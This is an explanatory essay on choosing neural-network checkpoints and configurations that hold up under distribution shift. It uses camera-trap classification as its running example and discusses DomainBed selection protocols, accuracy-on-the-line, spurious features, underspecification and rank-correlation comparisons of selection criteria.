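# Choosing models that hold up under distribution shift from neuron statistics on the training data

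## The problem of choosing a model before the data change

Training a neural network usually produces several models, including copies saved at different points in one training run and models from runs with different learning rates or other settings. Model selection means choosing which one to use. The standard method is to measure each model's accuracy on labelled examples held back from training and choose the most accurate. This works well as long as the model's future data resemble the held-back examples. When the data are going to change and nobody has labelled any of the new data yet, this method may lead to the wrong choice.

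Wildlife monitoring is a clear example of this problem. Biologists use camera traps, which are cameras left at a fixed spot and triggered by heat or movement. Suppose a team trains an animal classifier on labelled pictures from ten camera sites and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the network) every few hundred training steps. The team wants to use one checkpoint at an eleventh site, from which it has no labelled pictures. Several checkpoints score almost the same on held-out pictures from the ten old sites, but their scores may differ a good deal at the eleventh.

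Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse an animal classifier does at new sites. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, training on ten sites and testing on nine others. With empty frames removed, the classifier mislabelled 19% of pictures at the training sites and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, which is still a wide gap. The mix of species was similar in both groups of sites, so it probably does not explain the difference. The background is the more likely cause, since a fixed camera puts the same scene behind every animal and a network can learn the scene. Using all the training pictures from each site instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

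Beery and colleagues also saved two models from every experiment, one for the old sites and one for the new. They picked the model for new sites by its accuracy on labelled pictures from one extra site outside the training set, but the team in the example has no such pictures.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a study by Schneider and colleagues in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. That study tested older convolutional networks, but *Scout* (2026) reports that larger classifiers, on the scale of SpeciesNet with its more than 2,000 labels, still often lose accuracy at locations absent from their training data.

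### Domains and shifts

A domain is a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In practice, it is a data set collected in one particular way, such as all the pictures from one camera. A model is trained on source domains $P_1,\dots,P_M$ and has to work on an unseen target domain $P_T$, which differs from every source. This difference is the distribution shift. Data are in-distribution (ID) for a model if they come from the distribution of its training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise, so the same photograph can be ID for one model and OOD for another.

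Domain generalization means training on several source domains to get a classifier $h$ with a low expected error on the target,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big[\mathbf{1}(h(x)\neq y)\big],$$

using examples from $P_1,\dots,P_M$ only. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, draw a useful boundary around the idea. Converting a sensor's readings to other units changes the numbers but leaves the process that generated them alone, so they do not count it as a meaningful shift. A new user, a new phone or a new position on the body does count. Changing the set of classes makes a different task altogether.

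*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) sorts the fields neighbouring domain generalization by what target data each may use. Domain adaptation uses target examples, usually unlabelled, during training, and test-time adaptation adjusts the model while it is running on the target. Domain generalization uses no target data at any stage, so it must assume that the sources and target have something in common, and no measurement on the sources can confirm that assumption.

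### Right answers and warnings

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is used for two tasks that are easy to confuse. OOD generalization means giving the right answer on shifted data, so the classifier should still label a bobcat as a bobcat at the eleventh site. OOD detection means flagging inputs unlike the training data, so that a person or another system can disregard the model's answer. In a typical detection benchmark, the unfamiliar pictures belong to none of the model's classes, as when a network trained on the ten object categories of the CIFAR-10 data set receives photographs of house numbers. The model has no right answer to give, so a warning is the best possible output. Pictures from the new camera site do have right answers, and a detector that flagged them all would leave the biologists with no species counts.

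The distinction matters because *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) applies one idea to both detection and generalization. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. The last block of ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 neurons, so every picture yields 2,048 activations there. Liu and colleagues measure how fully the training data cover each neuron's range of activations. For detection, they check whether a new input's activations fall in well-covered parts of those ranges. For generalization, they average the coverage over all neurons to get one coverage score per model, and keep the model with the highest score.

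The paper's best-known result, a win over 21 earlier methods, is for detection, which means ranking inputs for a fixed model. Model selection means ranking models before any new input has arrived, so this result is not evidence that the coverage score picks good models.

### DomainBed's three protocols

Any rule for choosing among candidate models rests on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) made this point in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing domain generalization algorithms. Many earlier papers had not said how they chose their settings, so those settings may have been tuned on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete, and they built three such methods into DomainBed.

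Pooled source validation holds back a fifth of each source domain, combines the held-back parts and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This accuracy, called source-validation accuracy, is the standard selection criterion. The protocol assumes that target examples follow a distribution similar to that of the sources.

Leave-one-domain-out validation is meant to imitate the shift. With three source domains, it trains three models with identical settings, each on two of the domains, and scores each model on the domain left out. The settings with the best average score are then used to train a final model on all three domains. The method assumes that source and target domains are all drawn from some wider distribution over domains. It requires three extra training runs per candidate. The scores are also for the settings rather than the final model, which has no held-out source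 domain to be tested on. In DomainBed's comparison, the method did worse than pooled source validation on several data sets.

Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target domain. The camera-trap team cannot use it because those labels do not exist. If they did, the team could do better by training on them than by using them to pick a model. Oracle selection also distorts comparisons between algorithms. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that an algorithm with more hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) can be tuned more closely to the test data, so it can look better for that reason alone.

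Oracle results are still useful as an upper reference. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary training method that minimizes average error over all source examples, averaged 67.0% target accuracy over DomainBed's seven data sets with pooled source validation and 68.9% with oracle selection. The best of the eight rival algorithms reached 67.2% under source validation, so changing the selection method raised ERM's average more than switching to the best rival did. Nearly all of the oracle's gain came from Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap pictures, and Colored MNIST, an artificial set of digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain.

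Oracle accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the target data was used to select the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only 20 evaluations on the target data per algorithm and consider only the final checkpoint of each run. Their oracle selection can therefore score lower than source validation, as it did on Office-Home (67.1% against 67.5%), though that difference is within the noise. Liu and colleagues instead select the best checkpoint within a run by its accuracy on a fifth of the target data, so the two papers' oracle figures are not comparable.

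Target data can also leak in less obviously, through the design of the selection rule. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) separates choosing a configuration from designing the rule that chooses it. A rule may use only source data, but its designer may have settled on it after seeing which rules gave good target accuracy on the same benchmark. To avoid this, Zaveri designed a rule on two data sets, froze it, and then tested it on two others.

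### What the choice is between

"Model selection" covers at least three different choices, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The narrowest choice is between checkpoints from one run, which share initialization, data and settings and differ only in how long they have trained. Liu and colleagues test the coverage score on this choice by training for 5,000 steps and evaluating every 300. Napoli and Borin evaluated a hundred checkpoints per run and found that the choice can matter a lot. On shifts between data sets, their best combinations of three techniques improved on ordinary training by 2.31 percentage points when source validation chose the checkpoint and by 4.31 when an oracle did. On shifts between sensor positions, the gains were 2.00 and 7.61. Some of that gap is luck, since the oracle picks the highest of a hundred noisy target scores,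 but the sensor-position gap seems too large for luck to explain all of it.

Choosing a hyperparameter configuration means comparing separate runs that differ in settings such as learning rate and dropout. DomainBed draws 20 configurations at random for each algorithm and target domain. Zaveri compares 64 configurations, each trained for 200 updates so that they don't differ in training time.

The broadest choice is which training algorithm to use. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) train a selector that recommends an algorithm from the characteristics of the data set, before anyone has trained a model on it. Criteria based on a network's neurons cannot be used this early because they require a trained network.

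A criterion can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Early in a run, accuracy tends to rise on both old and new data, so any quantity that grows with training time will put the early checkpoints in roughly the right order, but it may be useless for comparing two finished runs. Comparing algorithms adds another problem, because some of them act directly on what a criterion measures. For example, RSC, one of the algorithms in Napoli and Borin's comparison, suppresses the most predictive features during training to force the network to use others. A score computed from neuron activations could well differ for such a network whether or not it classifies new data any better.

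### The four benchmarks

Most of the comparison between the coverage score and source-validation accuracy uses four of DomainBed's data sets, all of them photographs or drawings. The table's last column gives the target accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with ERM and pooled source validation, with each domain in turn as the target, in the order the table lists them.

| Data set | Domains | Images | Classes | Target accuracy by domain (%) |
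|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 10,729 | 5 | 97.6, 63.3, 72.2, 76.4 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 88.1, 78.0, 97.8, 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 | 62.7, 53.4, 76.5, 77.3 |
| TerraIncognita | camera sites L100, L38, L43, L46 | 24,788 | 10 | 50.8, 42.5, 57.9, 37.6 |

In the leave-one-domain-out test, the experimenter hides one domain, trains on the other three, and measures accuracy on the hidden one, then repeats this until every domain has been the target once and averages the four results. This is easy to confuse with leave-one-domain-out validation, which hides a source domain as well as the target in order to choose the settings. With sketches as the PACS target, for instance, the final model trains on art, cartoons and photos, while leave-one-domain-out validation would also train a model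 on art and cartoons alone and score it on photos.

The datasets contain different kinds of shift. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, PACS changes the style of depiction, and TerraIncognita, which uses pictures from Beery and colleagues, changes the camera site. Camera traps shoot bursts of up to five frames, and DomainBed splits each domain at random, so frames from one burst can land in both the training part and the validation part. Beery and colleagues kept each burst on one side of the split. Under a random split, source-validation accuracy may overstate how well a model does even at the training sites.

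Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that all of these data sets reflect realistic situations. They noted that the easiest approach for someone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. This objection applies less to TerraIncognita, because every new camera brings a new background and the classifier is meant to save people from labelling pictures by hand.

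## Does accuracy on held-out training data predict accuracy after a shift?

A selection criterion only has to rank the candidates correctly by target-domain accuracy, not predict the accuracy itself. The classifiers that Beery and colleagues tested made more than twice as many mistakes at new camera sites as at old ones. If every candidate's accuracy fell by the same amount, the best model at the old sites would still be the best at the new ones, and selecting by source-validation accuracy would find it. Whether the ranking stays the same depends on the shift and on how much the candidates differ.

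### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence in favour of source-validation accuracy comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after a rescaling of both axes:

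$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b.$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its inverse, the probit transform, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where small gains are hard to get. With $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, models with ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would have OOD accuracies of about 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%. All three lose accuracy, but they keep the same order because the slope $a$ is positive.

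The table gives some of the fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in (transformed) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built by the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another picture source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
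| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built by a similar procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (estimating an object's pose) | the same task with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (camera traps), pretrained networks | cameras absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | cameras absent from training | 63 | 0.536 |

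Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved the CIFAR-10 models along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not off it. Candidate models usually differ in these ways, which suggests that tuning for source accuracy could also improve target accuracy.

The fits in the table are weakest for camera traps, the case closest to that of the team choosing a model for an eleventh site. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the camera-trap pictures. The line also seemed to depend on weight decay, a hyperparameter that penalizes large weights, so two candidates with different weight decay can have the same source accuracy but different accuracy at new cameras.

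ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy even less well on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the model must spot tumours and the target is a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy ($R^2=0.44$), although noise with the same covariance as the pictures gave a much better fit ($R^2=0.93$).

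### Where the line could come from

Miller and colleagues offered a simple theory that shows what the line depends on. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Inputs from class $y$ follow a $d$-dimensional normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and changes $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy before the shift is $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Writing down the same expression after the shift and taking the probit gives

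$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term on the right is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term measures how far the classifier's direction $\theta$ points along the shift. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this term shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ and all the classifiers end up near one line.

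This argument assumes that $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are unrelated. That is plausible when somebody rebuilds a test set and small, accidental differences in collection change the pictures in ways that no model particularly relies on. It is much less plausible for camera traps, where the shift changes the background and a network may have learned to use the background. The models then differ in how much they depend on the background, and the second term is no longer small.

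### How a spurious feature reverses the ranking

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not do so reliably elsewhere. Suppose a classifier must tell bobcats from coyotes. The animal's shape gives the right answer for 80% of pictures at any site. At the old sites, bobcats mostly walk past rocks and coyotes mostly past grass, so the background gives the right answer for 90% of pictures. At the new site this pattern is largely reversed, so the background is right for only 30%. Each candidate classifier uses the background in a fraction $w$ of pictures and the shape in the rest, and which cue it uses is independent of which cue is right.

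| Reliance on background ($w$) | Accuracy at old sites (%) | Accuracy at new site (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 82 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 55 |
| 1 | 90 | 30 |

The two rankings are opposite, so their rank correlation is −1 and selecting by source-validation accuracy gives the worst candidate. Testing on more held-out pictures from the old sites would not help, because it would only confirm that the last model is 90% accurate there.

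The same example covers the milder cases. Let $s$ be the reliability of the shape, $p$ the reliability of the background at the old sites, and $q$ its reliability at the new one. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}=s+w(p-s),\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}=s+w(q-s).$$

If $p$ is 90% and $q$ falls only to 85%, the background is still a better guide than the shape, so models that rely on it lose accuracy but still rank ahead of the others. The ranking reverses only when $q$ drops below $s$. If $p$ equals $s$, all the candidates have the same accuracy at the old sites but can differ widely at the new one. We can measure $s$ and $p$ at the old sites, but not $q$.

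In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) proved that giving a linear regression model one more spurious feature can lower its in-distribution (ID) error and raise its out-of-distribution (OOD) error. In their data, invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the noise level of spurious features varies between environments. The result holds if the noise level changes enough.

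### Models that tie on the old data

The case where $p=s$ is an example of underspecification, as defined in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on other data, and the pipeline provides no basis for choosing among them.

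Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately, so many pairs of values fit the training counts and held-out counts from the same weeks equally well. Yet two such pairs gave forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

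D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict a person's eye pressure from genetic variants. Variants come in clusters whose members are nearly interchangeable as predictors, and each model used a different choice of one variant per cluster. The models performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20). The standard way of choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on British participants and no better on the others.

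Fifty ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, differing only in random seed, were 75.9% accurate on the validation set, give or take 0.11 points. Their similar validation accuracy still left considerable uncertainty about how each would do on shifted images.

Underspecification differs from the reversal in the bobcat example, where relying on the wrong feature raises source accuracy, so a selector has to accept lower source accuracy to get the better model. In an underspecified problem, a good model may already be among those with the highest source accuracy, but source accuracy cannot distinguish it from the others. A second criterion computed on the training data could then break the tie without lowering source accuracy, provided that it carries some information about the shift. This is probably the most favourable setting for a criterion like the coverage score.

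### Inverse correlations in real data

Reversals also occur outside constructed examples. Teney and colleagues studied Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no linear relationship between the two accuracies. They took ten copies of the image network DenseNet-121, each pretrained with a different random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers with higher accuracy on the hospitals seen in training had lower accuracy on the new one.

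The differences in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues widened the range with a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. The pattern was clearer across the 24,000 classifiers this method produced. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. The bobcat example produces this shape if a network first gets better at recognizing animals ($s$ rises) and then starts to rely on the background ($w$ rises).

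They then showed that the pattern is easy to miss. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in one plot, the falling trends disappeared and left a vertical stripe. Other studies may have missed the pattern because they compare only the models with the highest ID accuracy, so they can't find out whether a model with lower ID accuracy would have done better on the target.

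Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations of varying strength between ID and OOD accuracy in four of five further data sets. They recorded accuracy after every pass through the training data, for several training methods with ten seeds each, on Waterbirds, which tests whether a bird classifier relies on the background, and on a collection of research papers that changes over time. The pass with the highest ID accuracy tended not to have the highest OOD accuracy. The same trade-off appeared between training methods.

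Their evidence shows that a positive correlation can't be taken for granted, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show how common inverse correlations are. The trade-off also comes from the set of candidate models being compared, not from the task itself. On Camelyon17, methods that build in knowledge about tissue images simultaneously beat the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments.

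Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with features irrelevant to the task can make ID and OOD accuracy inversely correlated. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label, and corrupted the training labels with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for models that had not fully fitted the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. On Colored MNIST, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with a lot.

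Their explanation is that a network can memorize a wrongly labelled picture only by using details that have nothing to do with the label. These details do little harm on more data of the same kind but can do a lot of harm when they shift. For a linear classifier that uses $k$ such irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues proved that a shift makes it get a previously correct example wrong with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

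$$\Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest absolute weights on the irrelevant features, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, $\sigma$ is the shift's random spread, and $C$ is the classifier's largest margin, the farthest its score can be from the decision threshold. The bound requires $\tau\gamma k \ge C$, so that the combined push can outweigh the margin. Past that point, $\Gamma$ grows with $k$ and a mistake becomes almost certain. In the linear experiments, more training data raised ID accuracy at every noise level. With noisy labels, it lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger data set with the same noise rate has more wrong labels to memorize.

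A careful labelling project would produce far less than 50% label noise, and a team can avoid training until the network fits every wrong label. Memorizing wrong labels is therefore probably a smaller risk for camera-trap teams than the background. But it still matters when choosing between checkpoints, because later checkpoints have had more time to memorize.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the hard shifts

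Many benchmarks show a line even though reversals are possible. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is a fault of the benchmarks. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. One such condition, given in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the non-causal correlations reverse in the new data or become much noisier, which in the bobcat example means that $q$ falls far enough.

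Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then checked widely used data sets and found that most still show the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the sets came from DomainBed, also the source of the four benchmarks in the previous section, and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes iWildCam and Camelyon17. They argue that a benchmark with a strong line cannot test robustness to spurious correlations, because a model that uses every correlation in the training data does well on it. The Stanford article contrasts this with a lung X-ray data set in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model that looks for the tube would miss patients with a collapsed lung who have not been treated yet.

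"Misspecified" is a fair description of a benchmark with a line if the purpose is to test robustness to spurious features, but such a benchmark may be quite realistic for a team whose own shift is mild. When the line is strong, source-validation accuracy is already close to the best possible selection criterion, and another criterion can do better only by predicting the small deviations from the line. Without a line, another criterion has much more room to improve on source-validation accuracy. A criterion's average result over several benchmarks therefore depends on how many of each kind are included.

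Across models, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can be strongly correlated on a whole test set but negatively correlated on part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for examples on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. In some benchmarks, these examples made up more than half of the test set. Co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi reports in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. For instance, chest X-ray models with better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

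A method that looks for subsets where the trend reverses will tend to find some, so their size is hard to interpret by itself. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues partly address this by separating out examples that are simply hard to classify, and they report that the subsets are semantically coherent. Their result means that the biologists could use source validation to pick the model with the best average accuracy at the eleventh site and still get the worst one for a particular species.

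### Why a strong line can be useless for close calls

Even if accuracies before and after a shift follow a line as tightly as they do for CIFAR-10, source-validation accuracy may be nearly useless for a team's final choice because of restriction of range. A correlation measures how large the trend is compared with the scatter around it. When the candidates have similar source-validation accuracy, the trend accounts for almost no difference between them, but the scatter is as large as before.

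A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let target accuracy equal source accuracy minus a constant, plus a deviation specific to each model. If source accuracy has standard deviation $\sigma_x$ across the candidates and the deviations have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the correlation between the two accuracies is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

A varied collection of models with $\sigma_x=10$ percentage points and $\sigma_e=1$ has $r=0.995$, or $R^2=0.99$, similar to the fits that Miller and colleagues report. If the candidates' source accuracies are instead spread evenly over half a point, their standard deviation is about 0.14 points and $r$ falls to 0.14, even though the relation between the accuracies is the same.

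Model selection usually means choosing among networks with similar source accuracy, since it is easy to reject a network with 60% when another has 93%. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how source accuracy relates to target accuracy among checkpoints with similar source accuracy. They ran five training algorithms on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, for 540 runs in total, and saved 51 checkpoints in each run. In each run, they took the checkpoints within half a point of the best source-validation accuracy and correlated source with target accuracy in that group. They excluded runs with fewer than three such checkpoints.

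| Data set | Runs that counted (of 180) | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 104 | −0.045 |
| PACS | 128 | +0.138 |
| TerraIncognita | 74 | +0.065 |

Among checkpoints with nearly equal source accuracy, the remaining differences in source accuracy barely helped predict which would do best on the target. These groups averaged about six checkpoints per run, so the correlation for any one run is very noisy, but the average correlations cover dozens of runs. Correlations over whole training runs aren't directly comparable because they include the poor early checkpoints.

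Small validation sets add to the problem. Holding out a fifth of the pictures from three PACS source domains gives about 1,500 validation pictures on average. At 94% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 points, which is more than the half-point window. Part of this error cancels out when checkpoints are compared on the same pictures, but a gap of a tenth of a point is still only one or two pictures.

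The choice among checkpoints with nearly equal source accuracy can matter. Liu, Li and colleagues tried a rule that picks among them by the quality of their predicted probabilities. Compared with picking the checkpoint with the best source accuracy, the rule gave slightly higher target accuracy on average over 540 runs, but in 76 of them its choice was at least one point worse. So checkpoints with similar source accuracy can differ by a point or more on the target, in either direction.

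### No rule works for every shift

Liu, Li and colleagues proved that if the target domain can be anything, no rule that uses only source data always picks the best model. This holds even with just two candidates, $f_a$ and $f_b$, as long as they give different answers for at least one input $x$.

Consider two possible target domains. In one, every example is the input $x$ with the label $f_a(x)$, so $f_a$ is always right and $f_b$ always wrong. In the other, every example is $x$ with the label $f_b(x)$, and the reverse is true. The source data and the candidates are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one. A rule that chooses at random picks each model with the same probability in both cases. The probabilities of picking $f_a$ and $f_b$ add up to at most 1, so in at least one case the rule has at most a 50% chance of being right.

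The proof does not require a domain as extreme as one with a single picture. In the bobcat example, one model uses only the shape and is right 80% of the time, and another uses only the background. The shape model does better at a new site where the background model is right 30% of the time, and worse at one where the background model is right 95% of the time. Data from the ten old sites is the same in both cases, so it can't show which model will do better at the eleventh.

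The proof also applies to methods that use unlabelled target images, such as the comparison of different models' predictions in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). The two targets in the proof contain the same input and differ only in its label, so unlabelled images cannot distinguish them and these methods need an assumption of their own.

The result leaves room for source-only criteria that work on some kinds of shift. Liu, Li and colleagues also gave a condition under which the source order does carry over. Write each model's target accuracy as

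$$U_{\mathrm{tgt}}(\theta)=\psi\big(U_{\mathrm{src}}(\theta)\big)+\varepsilon(\theta),$$

where $\psi$ is an increasing function and $\varepsilon(\theta)$ is what is left over for that model. Let $\omega$ be the largest difference between any two models' leftovers. If one model has higher source accuracy than another, it also has higher target accuracy whenever the gap between their $\psi$ values is larger than $\omega$. Accuracy on the line is the case where $\psi$ is a straight line on the probit scale and $\omega$ is small. Near-ties fail the condition because the gap is smaller than $\omega$, and spurious features make $\omega$ large. The condition cannot be checked in advance, since computing $\omega$ takes labelled target data.

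Selecting models by source-validation accuracy means assuming that whatever helps a model on the source domains will also help it on the target, and to about the same extent for every candidate. A criterion based on neurons needs a different assumption, which for the coverage score is that a network makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar data if its training data have activated each neuron over more of its range. This assumption could hold for some shifts where the one about accuracy fails. Testing whether it does requires comparing both criteria with target accuracy on many shifts.

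## Using rank correlation to compare selection criteria

Source-validation accuracy is a percentage, while the coverage score is a unitless number between 0 and 1. The two can still be compared by how well each orders the candidate models, because selection needs only an ordering. Researchers test criteria on benchmarks that have target labels, which they hide during selection. They then use rank correlation to measure how well each criterion's ordering agrees with the ordering by target accuracy.

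### Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's tau

To compute Spearman's coefficient for $n$ candidates, rank them by the criterion from 1 (lowest) to $n$ (highest), rank them again by target accuracy, and take the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. Tied candidates share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the short formula then no longer holds.

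Kendall's tau counts pairs of candidates. A pair is concordant if the criterion and target accuracy put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order. Tau counts all misordered pairs equally, whereas Spearman's coefficient squares the differences in rank and so gives more weight to candidates that are many places out of position.

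Both coefficients stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, such as taking logarithms or using the probit scale with which Miller and colleagues straightened their plots. An ordinary correlation can change, and it could be low for a criterion that orders the models perfectly but has a curved relation to accuracy.

### Six checkpoints and three criteria

Suppose a training run produces six checkpoints. Criterion A is source-validation accuracy, and B and C are other criteria computed from the source data. For C, we have only the checkpoints' ranks.

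| Checkpoint | Target accuracy (%) | A (%) | B | C (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 2 | 66 | 88 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 3 | 70 | 92 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 4 | 72 | 94 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 5 | 71 | 95 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 6 | 68 | 96 | 0.30 | 5 |

The models' ranks are 1, 2, 4, 6, 5 and 3 by target accuracy and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 by criterion A, so the rank differences are 0, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, which gives $\rho=1-6\cdot14/210=0.60$. The squares add up to 2 for B and 26 for C.

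Selection regret is the target accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen candidate. Here it is $72$ minus the target accuracy of the checkpoint with the highest score.

| Criterion | Spearman's $\rho$ | Kendall's $\tau$ | Checkpoint chosen | Its target accuracy (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.47 | 6 | 68 | 4 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.87 | 5 | 71 | 1 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.20 | 4 | 72 | 0 |

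Criterion C has by far the lowest correlation but leads to the best choice, because it only misranks checkpoints below its top pick, and these errors don't affect which checkpoint is chosen. Criterion A has a respectable correlation, but its choice is hardly better than a random one, which would average 67.8% across the six checkpoints.

C's single success is weak evidence that it is the best criterion, because a random ordering would put the best of six checkpoints first one time in six. Rank correlation uses every candidate, so one lucky choice affects it less, but it also counts mistakes that do not affect the selection. A comparison of criteria should report both the correlation and the regret, over many runs.

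### How much regret a high correlation allows

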